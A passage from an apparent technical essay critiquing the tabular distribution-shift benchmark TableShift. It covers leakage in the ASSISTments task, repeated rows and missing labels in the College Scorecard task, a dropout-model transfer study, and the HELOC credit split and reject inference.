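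| During or after the answer | Number of hints; number of attempts; whether the student asked for all the hints; whether the first action was an attempt or a request for help; time to first response; "overlap time" |
| Unclear | Predicted boredom, concentration, confusion and frustration |

ASSISTments counts a problem as correct only if the student gets it right on the first attempt without asking for help. Any row with a hint therefore has the outcome "incorrect" by definition. A row with a second attempt almost always has that outcome too, since students seldom try again after a right answer. Including hints and attempts as features causes **leakage**, meaning that the features contain information about the outcome that wouldn't be available at the time of the prediction.

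According to EduData's summary of the full file, students got about 68% of problems right and asked for every available hint in about 12% of rows. Always predicting "right" would therefore be about 68% accurate. Rows where the student asked for every hint must count as incorrect, so predicting "wrong" for them and "right" for everything else would be about 80% accurate. This rule uses only one of these columns and leaves out the number of attempts and the first action.

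The four emotion columns are less of a worry. They may also leak information about the answer, because they come from an experimental detector, and ASSISTments notes that the exact sequence of hints and attempts is often important in work on such detectors. But at least half the rows share the same frustration value (0.361), and at least half share the same concentration value (0.767), so these two columns cannot give a model much information about most rows.

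### How leakage could produce the drop

Leakage explains the high score in the training schools but not, by itself, the low score in the withheld schools, where the same columns were available. I think the most likely explanation is that the columns distinguish wrong answers from right ones only if the student carries on after making a mistake. In one row printed in EduData, a student typed "00" as the answer to a problem on multiplying and dividing integers. The answer was wrong, but the student took no hints and did not try again, so the row shows one attempt and no hints, as it would for a typical right answer.

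Suppose a model predicts a right answer when a student made one attempt and used no hints, and a wrong answer otherwise. Of every 1,000 rows in the training schools, 695 are right. An accuracy of 94.3% would mean that the model identifies 248 of the 305 wrong answers and misses the 57 from students who stopped after one attempt without hints. In the withheld schools, 437 of every 1,000 rows are right, and an accuracy of 58.4% would mean that the model identifies 147 of the 563 wrong answers and misses 416. The rule would therefore produce both scores if 19% of wrong answers in the training schools and 74% in the withheld schools came after one attempt and no hints. Among all rows with one attempt and no hints, the share of right answers would fall from 92% to 51%.

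This would be concept shift, but it would come from what students do after a mistake and would not mean that they learn differently. Students who are only trying out a website might well leave after one wrong answer. Tests are another possible cause, because a student taking a test probably gets one attempt and no hints. However, the models have a column for test mode and could have learned to allow for this.

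The OOD scores fit this account because they are so similar. All eleven methods scored between 55.1% and 59.2%, and four with quite different designs scored 58.3%. Methods that relied on different patterns would probably have failed in more varied ways. This evidence is circumstantial. A much better test would be to count the wrong answers with one attempt and no hints at each school, which anyone with the public file could do.

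If this explanation is right, the 36-point drop measures how much harder it is to infer past answers from the log in ten small schools. A tutoring program that predicts answers in advance has no such log entries to use at any school. Both 94% and 58% would then be poor estimates of its accuracy, and the difference between them would be a poor estimate of how much accuracy it would lose at a new school. Later papers that reuse the task with the same columns, as is common with benchmarks, would have the same problem.

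The leak also affects Nastl and Hardt's test of whether models that use only causes of the outcome hold up better in new domains than models that use every feature. Across 16 tasks, they found that using every feature gave better accuracy in both old and new domains. For ASSISTments, they classed the numbers of hints and attempts as causes of a correct answer. But the number of attempts is surely an effect, because a student makes a second attempt after getting the first one wrong. Both sets of features therefore contain the leak, so comparing them on this task shows little about causes. The other 15 tasks still support their general finding.

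### A fairer test with the same data

The obvious fix is to remove the six columns that record what happened during or after the answer, and preferably the four emotion columns too. Removing all ten leaves five features, none of which describes the student, so a useful model would also need the student's record on earlier problems.

*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) shows how to build such features from the same 2012–13 log. It uses 13 features, including the student's recent and accumulated accuracy, the time since earlier work, and the difficulty of the problem. The history features summarize only the student's earlier interactions, which rules out the kind of leak found in TableShift. For difficulty, the paper divides the data into five parts and calculates each row's value from the other four, so a row's own answer doesn't affect its features. A test on new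 schools would have to calculate difficulty from the training schools alone. Otherwise the withheld students' answers would affect the features used to test the model.

History features also make accuracy depend on when the model is tested. When a school joins, its students have no record, so the model has to rely on features of the problem until they have answered a few. A tester could report accuracy separately for each student's first ten problems and for later ones. A company could then see whether the model is weak at new schools in general or only on students' first problems, in which case it could wait before using the predictions.

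The log has about 650 schools, enough for a better split. A tester could divide them into ten groups at random, withhold each group in turn, and score every school with a model trained without it. At ρ = 0.05, and with enough rows per school, differences between schools would contribute about 0.4 points to the standard error of the average accuracy, compared with 3.5 points with ten test schools. The scores would also show how much accuracy varies from school to school, and whether it is lower in schools with few rows. A school deciding whether to trust the predictions could look up how the model did in schools of similar size.

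## New kinds of college: degree completion and student dropout

When each row of a table is a student, testers can withhold one university to learn whether a model built at others works on its students, as in the study of dropout at four US universities cited earlier as an example of successful transfer. When each row is a college, a single college supplies too few rows for a test, so testers withhold a whole type of college (art schools, for example), as in TableShift's College Scorecard task.

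### Withholding types of college

The Department of Education compiles the College Scorecard, a public table about US colleges. Gardner and colleagues used it to build a task in which a model predicts whether a college has a low completion rate. The rate is low if fewer than 50% of first-time, full-time students at a four-year college finish within six years. The model uses 118 features, according to Nastl and Hardt.

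The grouping variable is the Carnegie Classification, a scheme from the early 1970s that sorts colleges into types. Gardner and colleagues list six held-out types: seminaries and Bible colleges, art and design schools, other special-focus colleges, private non-profit associate's colleges, colleges that award both associate's and bachelor's degrees, and large master's universities. The TableShift project site adds two more: bachelor's colleges with diverse fields and for-profit four-year colleges that mainly award associate's degrees. It helps to check which list the software applies before comparing results on this task.

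Low completion is much more common among the withheld types, at 31.1% of OOD test rows compared with 12.7% of ID test rows. The table gives accuracies for five of the 19 methods, including Domain MixUp, which its designers intended for new domains. The last two columns, calculated from the base rates, give the share of the constant predictor's errors that each method avoids.

| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap in points | Errors avoided, ID | Errors avoided, OOD |
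|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 95.7% | 88.5% | −7.2 | 66% | 63% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.8% | 85.9% | −8.9 | 59% | 55% |
| XGBoost | 94.2% | 83.0% | −11.2 | 54% | 45% |
| LightGBM | 93.9% | 82.2% | −11.7 | 52% | 43% |
| Domain MixUp | 91.2% | 74.6% | −16.6 | 31% | 18% |
| Always "not low" | 87.3% | 68.9% | −18.4 | 0% | 0% |

The constant predictor scores 18.4 points lower on the withheld college types than on the familiar ones, a larger drop than for any of the 19 methods. CatBoost beats it by 8.4 points on the familiar types and by 19.6 on the withheld ones, so CatBoost would help someone making predictions for seminaries and art schools more than they might expect from the shift gap.

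A smaller gap than the constant predictor's does not mean that the base rate explains everything, however. Take π, s and c from the earlier formula for accuracy, with low completion as the positive outcome. The constant predictor is wrong on a share π of all rows, and the model is wrong on π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − c). The share of errors avoided is therefore

errors avoided = s − (1 − c)(1 − π)/π

Strict label shift does not change s or c, so when π rises, the subtracted term shrinks and the share of errors avoided should rise or stay the same. XGBoost's share falls from 54% to 45%, which is more than row-level sampling noise would explain, so something besides the base rate must have changed. CatBoost's share falls by only three percentage points, well within the noise. On these figures, the best model is about as useful for the new types as for the old ones.

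### Colleges that appear many times

The Scorecard covers the roughly 6,000 to 7,000 US colleges and trade schools whose students can receive federal aid. The task has 124,699 rows, or about 18 to 21 per college. The source data begin in 1996, so each row probably represents one college in one year.

Random splitting affects the ID score because it puts rows from the same college in both the training set and the ID test. If a college has 18 rows and 80% of all rows are randomly assigned to training, a row in the ID test has about 14 others from its college in the training set, and the chance of having none is practically zero. Colleges change slowly, so one that graduated 35% of its students last year will seldom graduate more than half this year, and its size, location and fees will be much the same. A model with 118 features can learn to recognise individual colleges and repeat their results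 from neighbouring years.

The 95.7% would then measure how well CatBoost predicts a missing year for a college whose other years were in the training data. Part of the 7.2-point gap would come from testing on new colleges, whatever their type, and only the rest from testing on new types. If CatBoost scored 92% on new colleges of the training types, for example, 3.7 points of the gap would come from the colleges being new and 3.5 from their types being new. To measure the two separately, a tester could also withhold a random tenth of the colleges in the training types, with all their years, and score the model on them.

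The repeats also complicate Nastl and Hardt's comparison of all 118 features with the 11 they judged to be clear causes of completion. The full set identifies a college much more precisely than those 11 do, so some of its advantage in the ID test may come from recognizing repeated colleges.

### Why so few colleges have "low" completion

Gardner and colleagues chose the 50% threshold because it is close to the median completion rate in the dataset. So about half of the rows should count as low, but only 12.7% of the ID test rows do.

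Missing values would explain this. The outcome exists only for four-year colleges, and a large share of US institutions are community colleges and trade schools with shorter courses. In Python, testing whether a missing number is below 0.5 returns "false", so every college without a four-year completion rate gets the label "not low" unless the programmer removes those rows first. The list of withheld types also suggests that these rows stayed in, since it includes private associate's colleges, where most students are not on four-year courses.

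If half of the recorded rates are below 50%, then about 25% of the ID rows and about 62% of the OOD rows have a recorded rate. The rise in the base rate from 12.7% to 31.1% could then be entirely because a larger share of the withheld colleges are four-year colleges, even if their students are just as likely to graduate as students elsewhere.

The meaning of the shift gap would change too. Two-year colleges are easy to recognise, so suppose a model labels every row without a completion rate correctly and makes all its mistakes on the others. CatBoost's 4.3% error in the ID test would then fall on 25.4% of the rows, giving 83% accuracy on colleges with a real completion rate. Its 11.5% error on the withheld types would fall on 62.2% of the rows, giving 82%. The 7.2-point gap would shrink to less than two points, and XGBoost's from 11.2 points to about 4.5.

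These figures depend on the guess about missing values and on the assumption that half of the recorded rates are low in both sets. Counting the empty cells in the completion-rate column would show whether the guess is right. The 118 features should also be checked for the share of students who finish in the expected four years, which the Scorecard records and R-universe's *Package 'collegeScorecard'* lists beside the six-year rate. If that column is included, it reveals much of what the model is meant to predict.

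### Too few withheld rows

The withheld types have only 1,503 rows, 1.2% of the table. They include several hundred large master's universities, which at one row per year would fill 1,503 rows in about five years, even without counting the seminaries, art schools and other withheld types. The withheld rows must therefore come from a small part of the period since 1996.

The Carnegie column may be empty in most years. Gardner and colleagues put every row outside the listed types in the training domain. If that includes rows with no type, the training set contains the withheld art schools and seminaries in rows from other years, and the OOD test, like the ID test, would include colleges the model was trained on. The OOD rows would also come from only one or two years, while the ID rows would span the whole period, so the gap between the two results would reflect a change of date as well as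 a change of type.

This is an inference from the row counts, but anyone with the data can check it by comparing the college identifiers on both sides of the split. If some colleges appear on both sides, the fix is to look up each withheld college's type in the year that records it and remove all of that college's rows from training. Until someone does this, the College Scorecard gap is weak evidence about how models perform on new types of college.

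### Withholding a university

Josh Gardner led both TableShift and the dropout study, but with different co-authors. Each row of the dropout data describes a first-year student on a four-year degree at one of four public US universities. The model predicts whether the student will enrol at the same university the following autumn. Its inputs are records of courses, grades, failed and abandoned units, school test scores, demographics and intended subjects. All of these are available well before the outcome, unlike the hints and attempts in the ASSISTments task.

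They trained on students from before autumn 2019 and tested on the autumn 2019 intake, so even the local model, trained at the university where they tested it, had to predict for new students. Repeated rows therefore do not inflate its score, though they probably inflate the in-distribution score for the Scorecard.

The universities did not share student records, only finished models. Gardner and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

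- Direct transfer applies one other university's model unchanged.
- Voting transfer averages the predicted probabilities from the other three universities' models, with equal weights.
- Stacked transfer trains a new model at the target university, with the other models' predictions as extra features.

Only stacked transfer needs past student records from the target university. The table gives the change in ROC-AUC relative to the local model for logistic regression, which did best overall. Negative numbers mean the borrowed model ranked students less well than the local one.

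| Target university | Training students | Students who return | Direct transfer, worst to best | Voting transfer | Standard error for voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 80% | −0.057 to −0.015 | −0.022 | 0.016 |
| B | 1,000 | 57% | −0.041 to +0.004 | +0.025 | 0.062 |
| C | 20,000 | 94% | −0.094 to −0.043 | −0.050 | 0.030 |
| D | 30,000 | 98% | −0.039 to +0.019 | +0.003 | 0.066 |

Three of the twelve direct transfers were significantly worse than the local model: D's model at A, and the models from A and B at C. A university that borrows a single model takes a risk, because it can't tell in advance whether it has picked a good one. Averaging reduces that risk. Stacking gave changes between 0.000 and +0.026, none significant, so a university with its own records gained little from adding the other models.

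None of the four differences for voting transfer is significant at the 5% level, although the one at C comes close, with a p-value of 0.096. The earlier finding that the combined votes do about as well as a local model rests on this, but the estimates are imprecise. At B, which is small, and at D, where hardly any students leave, the 95% intervals extend to a loss of about 0.10 or more. Weighting the four estimates by their precision, and treating them as independent, gives an average loss of 0.024 with a standard error of 0.013. There is probably a small loss, which many universities would accept if they had no records to train on.

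The local models also lacked some useful features, because the team made the four datasets compatible by dropping any that some universities didn't record or defined too differently. A university building its own model could keep these features and might do better than the local models in the study. However, the borrowed models worked only because the team had spent a year converting four sets of records into one format. A university that skipped this work could expect worse results from a borrowed model.

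The four logistic regressions weighted the features differently. Gardner and colleagues found cosine similarities of 0.17 to 0.46 between the models' coefficients, where 1 means two models weight the features in the same proportions and 0 means the weightings have nothing in common. Models with different weights can still rank students similarly when features overlap, as several measures of grades do. Similarity also predicted transfer poorly, since C's coefficients were least like D's, yet D's model did better at C than the models from A and B.

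### A good ranking with the wrong probabilities

About 2% of first-year students leave D and 43% leave B, a difference that ROC-AUC does not reflect. A rule that predicts every student will return would be 98% accurate at D and 57% accurate at B, but its ROC-AUC would be 0.5 at both. The Scorecard gaps are differences in accuracy between colleges, whereas the dropout study compares the ROC-AUC of two models on the same students. This may partly explain why the Scorecard gaps are large and the dropout study's losses are modest.

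B would notice the difference as soon as it used the predicted probabilities. Dropout rates are about 20% at A, 6% at C and 2% at D. If each model kept predicting its own university's average, the average of their predictions for B would be about 9%, while B's actual dropout rate is 43%. An adviser who contacted only students with a predicted risk above 50% would miss most of those who leave. Contacting the few hundred students with the highest predicted risk would avoid this problem.

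If strict label shift roughly holds, B can also correct the probabilities with the earlier odds formula. B needs only its overall dropout rate, which US universities already have to report, so it is better placed to make this correction than the German universities described above.

### Whether borrowed models are less fair

A model can transfer well on average but badly for some students. Gardner and colleagues divided students into four groups by sex and by whether they belonged to an under-represented minority, then took the difference between the highest and lowest ROC-AUC among the groups.

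| University | Gap between groups, local model | Gap between groups, voting transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.140 | 0.122 |
| B | 0.311 | 0.255 |
| C | 0.121 | 0.083 |
| D | 0.321 | 0.364 |

Voting transfer narrowed the gap at three universities and widened it at university D, but none of these changes was large compared with its standard error. Across all the models, overall ROC-AUC was not associated with the size of the gap after Gardner and colleagues controlled for university and transfer method. In 17 of 24 cases, the model performed worst on women outside the minority groups. The differences looked much smaller when sex and minority status were considered separately.

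The gaps are partly noise, because the highest of four noisy scores will exceed the lowest even if the model performs equally well for every group. If the scores are equally precise, the expected gap from noise alone is about 2.06 times the standard error of one score. At A that is about 0.05, well below the measured 0.140, so the inequality there is probably real. At D it is about 0.16, half the measured 0.321. The study provides no evidence that borrowing a model makes a university's predictions less fair, but it could easily have missed a moderate change at B or D.

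### A new college and a new type of college

The dropout study withheld universities that resembled the ones in training. All four were public, American and large enough to keep detailed records, and they taught the same kinds of degree. Other studies that Gardner and colleagues cite went further afield:

- The liberal arts college's model, described earlier, found an average of 10 percentage points fewer of the at-risk students at its partner institutions, which had different profiles.
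- Models that detect students' emotions in tutoring software transferred poorly between student populations, especially to rural students.
- Models of academic achievement trained on US students did much worse in less developed countries.

These results fit the idea that models lose more performance on a new type of college than on a new college of a familiar type, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show how much more.

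Withholding single colleges does not show how much harder it is to predict a model's accuracy at a college of a new type. Suppose that accuracy varies between colleges of the same type with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the averages for different types vary with a standard deviation of 5. If a tester knows the average for a type, the error in predicting accuracy at a new college of that type has a standard deviation of 3 points. For a college of a new type, it is √(3² + 5²), or 5.8 points, and testing more colleges of the old types would not reduce it. The tester can estimate the variation between types only by withholding each type in turn, and needs many types to estimate it well. TableShift withholds all its chosen types at once and reports one accuracy for the mixture, so its users cannot tell whether the model did equally badly on seminaries, art schools and large universities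 or badly on just one of them.

The features are also more likely to change their meaning. A low maths score that predicts dropout elsewhere may predict nothing at an art school, which may admit students on their portfolios. A model can learn this difference only from data on art schools or similar institutions, and tests on other universities will not reveal whether it has.

The dropout study is encouraging for a public university with no usable records, and averaging several universities' models is a sensible start. A seminary has much less evidence to rely on. If it knows the outcomes of even one past intake, it should test the borrowed model on those students before relying on it for new ones.

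## Credit-risk bands: home equity loans

Gardner and colleagues created the two groups in TableShift's home equity task by splitting the data at a threshold on a numeric feature and withholding everyone on one side, whereas schools and colleges exist independently of any benchmark.

A home equity line of credit lets homeowners borrow, up to a limit, against the part of their home's value that they own. In 2018 FICO, whose credit scores many US lenders use, released 10,459 anonymized records of such credit lines for an explainable machine learning competition. The customers had asked for between $5,000 and $150,000, according to Hugging Face's *HELOC*. The task is to predict from their credit reports whether they will repay within two years. In *Heloc credits*, Kurzelewski and Radzikowski count 5,000 customers who repaid and 5,459 who did not.

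The table has 23 features, such as the age of the oldest account and the share of the credit card limit in use. One feature, the external risk estimate, is a credit score from an outside company, with higher scores for safer borrowers. Kurzelewski and Radzikowski trained an XGBoost model and then shuffled one column at a time to see how much the model relied on it. Shuffling the external risk estimate hurt the model's performance about nine times as much as shuffling the next most important column. They could also predict the estimate from the other features with an average error of 5.5%, so it is largely a summary of the rest of the credit report.

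Gardner and colleagues split the data at an estimate of 63, a threshold they took from a winning entry in the competition. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, the entry by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), has a step at the same value. Their model adds up risk points, and an estimate below 63 gives a borrower enough points from this feature alone for an 81.9% chance of default. Repayment differs a lot between the two sides of the split, as expected when the threshold comes from a model of default.

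### Which borrowers are in the training data

The training side has 2,776 rows, split into 2,220 for training, 278 for validation and 278 for the ID test. The withheld side has 7,683 rows, of which 6,914 are in the OOD test. Positive rows make up 25.5% of the ID test and 56.9% of the OOD test.

Gardner and colleagues write that they trained on borrowers with estimates above 63 and withheld the rest, and TableShift's web page gives the same direction for the split. However, their two descriptions of the outcome would give the rows opposite labels. The outcome is repayment of the loan in their summary of the tasks, but falling at least 90 days behind on payments within two years in the detailed description. The class counts show which description matches the software.

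The withheld side has about 0.569 × 7,683 = 4,372 positive rows. Subtracting these from the total for each outcome gives the number that must be on the training side:

| If "positive" means | Positive rows in the whole file | Left for the training side | Implied share of the training side | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 5,000 | 628 | 22.6% | 25.5% |
| Did not repay | 5,459 | 1,087 | 39.2% | 25.5% |

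The measured share comes from only 278 rows, so its standard error is 2.6 percentage points. It is about one standard error from the share expected if the positive label means "repaid", and more than five from the share expected if it means "did not repay". The positive label therefore almost certainly means "repaid", and only about a quarter of the training borrowers repaid, compared with 57% of the withheld ones. Because borrowers with low estimates default more often, the training borrowers must be the ones with low estimates, which is the reverse of the published description. Anyone with the data can confirm this by looking up the highest estimate in the training set.

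Going by the numbers, the experiment imitates a lender that knows only risky customers and is offered safer ones. If its model keeps expecting what it learned, the lender turns away people who would have repaid. Gardner and colleagues motivate the split with the "credit gap", the tendency of marginalized groups to have lower credit scores. That motivation suggests the opposite shift, in which a lender that knows only safe customers starts lending to riskier ones and loses money on bad loans if its model doesn't adjust.

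TableShift's total of 10,459 rows includes 588 that are blank except for the outcome. Every other field in them holds −9, a code for missing information. OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023) leaves these rows out and has 9,871 left. If the software compares −9 with 63 like any other number, all the blank rows fall on the low side and make up 21% of the training data.

The repayment rates support this guess. The class counts before and after cleaning show that 265 of the 588 blank rows belong to customers who repaid. Removing them from the 628 repaid loans leaves 363 among the 2,188 borrowers with a real estimate, or 17%. That is close to the 18% implied by Chen and colleagues' figure for borrowers below 63. The withheld group would have no blank rows, so the groups would also differ in how much the lender knows about its customers.

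### Methods that turn everyone down

Gardner and colleagues tested twelve methods on this task. The table gives each method's accuracy, along with the accuracies of the two constant predictors. MLP is a plain neural network, and ResNet and SAINT are more elaborate ones.

| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 72.7% | 58.2% | −14.5 |
| MLP | 73.4% | 53.8% | −19.6 |
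| LightGBM | 64.7% | 42.1% | −22.6 |
| ResNet | 74.8% | 43.1% | −31.7 |
| XGBoost, SAINT and six others | 74.5% | 43.1% | −31.4 |
| Always "not repaid" | 74.5% | 43.1% | −31.4 |
| Always "repaid" | 25.5% | 56.9% | +31.4 |

Eight of the twelve methods have the same scores on both tests, to three digits, as a rule that predicts nobody will repay. One such match could be an accident, but eight surely are not, so these methods must have given all or nearly all borrowers the same prediction. ResNet's extra 0.3 points in the ID test come from a single row out of 278.

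This is a reasonable result of tuning for accuracy. When only 17% of the scored borrowers repay, few credit reports justify a predicted repayment probability above 50%, and it is hard to get higher accuracy than a model that never predicts repayment. The validation set also has only 278 rows, too few for tuning to favor a setting that correctly picks out a handful of exceptions. These eight methods would have the same accuracies if they had learned nothing from the features, so their 31.4-point gap is just the change in the base rate.

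Gardner and colleagues publish LightGBM's gap for the task, −22.58 points. XGBoost's gap is larger, at −31.4 points, but LightGBM is less accurate than the constant predictor, by almost 10 points in the ID test and 1 point in the OOD test. Its gap is smaller because it started from a lower ID accuracy. Gardner and colleagues chose LightGBM for its validation accuracy, but it classified 27 fewer rows correctly than XGBoost in the ID test. With so few rows, luck partly determined which of the two gaps was published.

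CatBoost did learn something that carried over to the withheld group. It scored 1.8 points below the constant predictor in the ID test but 15.1 points above it in the OOD test. Still, its OOD accuracy of 58.2% is only 1.3 points better than predicting that everyone in the withheld group will repay, a rule that a lender with data on risky customers would have had no reason to choose.

The base rates are probably artificial. No lender could survive if more than half its home equity customers defaulted, so FICO presumably picked the records to have similar numbers of each outcome. If the true default rate was 5% and FICO selected on the outcome alone, restoring the true rate would multiply the odds of repayment by (0.95/0.05) ÷ (5,000/5,459), or 20.7. The repayment rates would then be about 88% in the training group and 96% in the withheld one. The constant predictor would predict "repaid",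 and its accuracy would be about 9 points higher on the withheld group. The same borrowers, split at the same risk estimate, would then seem to show that models do better on new customers.

### Ranking can survive when the threshold fails

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* used the same split but measured ROC-AUC. Its nine models scored between 0.70 and 0.74 on the training side, and the largest gap on any of the study's three tasks was 0.060. Their ROC-AUC on the withheld borrowers should therefore be at least about 0.64, well above the 0.5 of a constant predictor. These models differ from the twelve that Gardner and colleagues tested, which could explain part of the contrast. But a single model can also show a large gap in accuracy and none in ROC-AUC.

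Suppose a lender's only feature is whether a borrower's card balances are low or high, and that it has 1,000 borrowers in each group:

| Group | Balances | Borrowers | Repaid | Share repaid | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Low | 300 | 135 | 45% | 45% |
| Training | High | 700 | 120 | 17% | 17% |
| Withheld | Low | 600 | 420 | 70% | 45% |
| Withheld | High | 400 | 149 | 37% | 17% |

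Both predictions are below 50%, so the model classifies every borrower as "not repaid". Its accuracy is 74.5% in the training group and 43.1% in the withheld group, exactly as in the benchmark. But borrowers with low balances are still more likely to repay, and the model ranks them higher, so its ROC-AUC is 0.65 in the training group and 0.66 in the withheld group.

With a threshold of 30% instead of 50%, the model would predict "repaid" for borrowers with low balances. Without retraining, its accuracy would rise 24 points to 67.1% on the withheld group and fall 3 points on the training group. The lender could find a suitable threshold from the new group's base rate alone. The odds correction described earlier multiplies the predicted odds by (0.569/0.431) ÷ (0.255/0.745), or 3.86, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 50% to 21%. The corrected predictions of 76% and 44%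 fall on the correct side of 50% for both kinds of borrower, though they are somewhat above the true 70% and 37% because this example is not strict label shift.

The accuracies don't show whether this would help XGBoost. It may have ranked the borrowers sensibly but given them all probabilities under 50%, or it may have given them all the same probability. Reporting ROC-AUC for the same trained models would distinguish these two cases.

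A lender would base its threshold on the profit from repaid loans and the losses from defaults, rather than use 50%. If a default loses $5 for every $1 that a repaid loan earns, lending is profitable only when the probability of repayment exceeds 5/6, or about 83%, so the lender needs predicted probabilities that are accurate near 83%. Accuracy at a 50% threshold gives equal weight to turning away a borrower who would have repaid and lending to one who defaults. ROC-AUC measures only how well the model ranks borrowers, not whether its probabilities are accurate. Neither metric would be enough for deciding which home equity loans to approve.

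The ROC-AUC figures also look worse than they should beside results for the whole file. Kurzelewski and Radzikowski report about 0.80 for XGBoost on all borrowers, but much of that comes from easy comparisons between borrowers on opposite sides of the cut. A rule based only on which side of 63 a borrower is on would put 87% of the repaid loans on the safe side and 39% of the unpaid ones on the risky side, for a ROC-AUC of 0.63. Within either band this rule is useless, because all the borrowers are on the same side. A model that scores 0.72 within the training band could therefore reach 0.80 on the full range.

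### No overlap between the two sides

The base rate changes between the two groups, but this is not label shift in the strict sense, which requires borrowers who repaid to have the same distribution of features in both groups. Here, their estimates fall on opposite sides of 63 in the two groups. Several papers nevertheless describe the task as label shift. *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts* (2026) lists "label distribution" as the variable that defines the split.

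The name matters because it suggests a remedy. *AdapTable* (2024), a method for adapting a trained model to a new group without labels, includes a component for changes in the base rate and uses this task as one of its six tests. Its description of the split correctly names the external risk estimate. Correcting for the base rate may well help here, as it did in the example with card balances, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

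The standard remedy for covariate shift fails outright. It gives each training row a weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_train(x)

so that rows resembling the new group count for more. If a model of voting is trained in the North and used in the South, and southern voters are older, the tester can give older northern voters more weight. This works only if the groups **overlap**, meaning that every kind of row in the new group has some chance of appearing in training. In the home equity split, no withheld borrower has an estimate on the training side, so p_new(x) is zero for every training row. All the weights are zero and nothing is left to train on. For the withheld borrowers p_train(x) is zero, and the weight would require dividing by zero.

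The model has to extrapolate, and the training data can't show which extrapolation is right. Suppose that 10% of borrowers with an estimate of 50 repay, and 20% of those with an estimate of 60 do. The odds of repayment then rise from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25. A logistic regression assumes that the odds keep rising by this factor for every ten points, which gives a 24% chance of repayment at 63 and 56% at 80. As explained earlier, a decision tree that uses only the estimate would keep predicting about 24% for everyone above 63. Both models could fit the training borrowers equally well, yet a lender that requires a 50% chance of repayment would approve a customer with an estimate of 80 if it used the logistic regression, but not if it used the tree.

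Knowledge from outside the data can narrow the range. Chen and colleagues explain that FICO asked competitors to build models in which risk only rises or only falls as certain features increase. If a higher external estimate can never make a borrower riskier, then a borrower at 80 is at least as likely to repay as an otherwise identical borrower at 63. This sets a minimum for the chance of repayment at 80, but no maximum. The constraint would stop a flexible model from rating the safest customers as riskier than otherwise identical customers with lower estimates, but a lender still couldn't use it to determine whether their chance of repayment is 30% or 90%.

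Dropping the estimate from the features only partly restores overlap with the training set, because the remaining columns predict the estimate with an average error of 5.5%, or about 3.5 points near the cut at 63. Borrowers at 62 and 65 will often have similar credit reports, but a borrower at 85 will seldom resemble anyone in the training set. Even where the reports match, the weighting is valid only if the estimate adds no further information about repayment, and a company that sells such estimates presumably believes that it does.

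The single OOD accuracy averages over borrowers just past the cut and borrowers far beyond it, so results by distance from the cut are also worth reporting. A tester could divide the withheld borrowers into five-point bands and give the ROC-AUC and the average predicted and actual repayment rates in each. If the predictions are good up to 70 and then get worse, a lender would know how far it can extend its model before it needs new data.

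### What lenders cannot see

Real lenders have a closely related problem because they learn whether an applicant repays only if they make the loan. Their training data therefore contain only accepted applicants, but they must make predictions for everyone who applies. If a lender accepts only people with estimates above 63, it has no record of whether people below 63 would have repaid.

A tester can imitate this lender by swapping the two sides of TableShift's split. Models would train on the 7,683 borrowers with high estimates and be tested on the others, preferably without the blank rows. This larger training set has a repayment rate of 57%, so models would gain less from predicting the same outcome for everyone. The constant predictor would now predict "repaid", and its accuracy would fall from 57% to about 17% on the low-scoring borrowers with a real estimate.

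Even the swapped test would probably be too easy. FICO's file records what happened in the two years after each account was opened, so every customer in it must have received a credit line. Lenders may have accepted those with low estimates because of a high income or a long relationship with the bank, neither of which is among the 23 features. Rejected applicants with the same low estimates may well have been worse risks.

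This second kind of selection can mislead a model even where accepted and rejected applicants overlap. For applicants with features x, the chance of repayment is

p(repay | x) = a · p(repay | x, accepted) + (1 − a) · p(repay | x, rejected)

where a is the share of these applicants whom the lender accepts. The lender knows a and can estimate the first probability, but it never observes the second. Suppose 100 people apply with identical credit reports. A loan officer meets them, accepts the 20 who seem most reliable, and 16 of those repay. A model trained on the records would learn an 80% chance of repayment for this report. If 40 of the 80 rejected applicants would have repaid, the true figure is 56%.

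**Reject inference** methods try to account for rejected applicants. The simplest method reweights the accepted applicants. If the lender accepts 20% of applicants with a certain kind of credit report, each accepted applicant of that kind counts five times, to represent themselves and four rejected applicants. This is correct when the acceptance decision depended only on recorded features, so it would fail for the loan officer's decisions, which also depended on unrecorded information. It also can't represent kinds of applicants the lender never accepted, because there is no one to reweight.

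Another approach trains a model on the accepted applicants, uses it to guess the outcomes of the rejected ones, and retrains on both. Lenders often make the guesses more pessimistic than the model's predictions. But the guesses add no new facts about the rejected applicants, so any improvement must come from the assumptions behind them. A third approach models acceptance and repayment together and allows unrecorded influences on the two to be correlated. In principle, it can account for a loan officer's use of unrecorded information, but its results depend heavily on the assumed form of the correlation.

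A lender can't check any of these methods on its usual records, because a test set of accepted customers has the same bias as the training set. A method could appear to make the model worse even though it improves predictions for rejected applicants, or appear to help when it makes those predictions worse.

### Testing on applicants accepted at random

A lender could avoid this problem by accepting a small random sample of applicants. It could then train models on customers accepted in the ordinary way and test them on the random sample, which would represent everyone who applies, including people the lender would normally turn down. This would be an OOD test with a real deployment group instead of a simulated one.

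The lender could use the same random sample to test whether reject inference helps. It could train one model on accepted customers alone and another that adds rejected applicants with guessed outcomes, then compare the two on the sample. It could also vary how pessimistic the guesses are and see which come closest to the actual default rate among the randomly accepted applicants.

Random acceptance is expensive, which is why such data are rare. With 1,000 randomly accepted loans, the standard error of a model's accuracy is at most 1.6 percentage points. If 400 of them default and each default costs $500, the test costs $200,000, which a large lender making small loans might accept. Home equity lines are much larger, and at an average loss of $20,000 each, the same 400 defaults would cost $8 million.

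A lender can spend less by varying the odds of acceptance. It might accept one in five applicants just below its usual cut and one in fifty far below it, then count each accepted applicant five or fifty times, respectively, in the test. Since every applicant has some chance of acceptance, the groups overlap and the weights are finite. The estimate for the riskiest applicants will be noisy because it depends on a few loans with large weights. But the lender is least likely to accept these applicants under any model, so it can tolerate more uncertainty about them than about applicants close to the cut.

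## New hospitals and new kinds of patient

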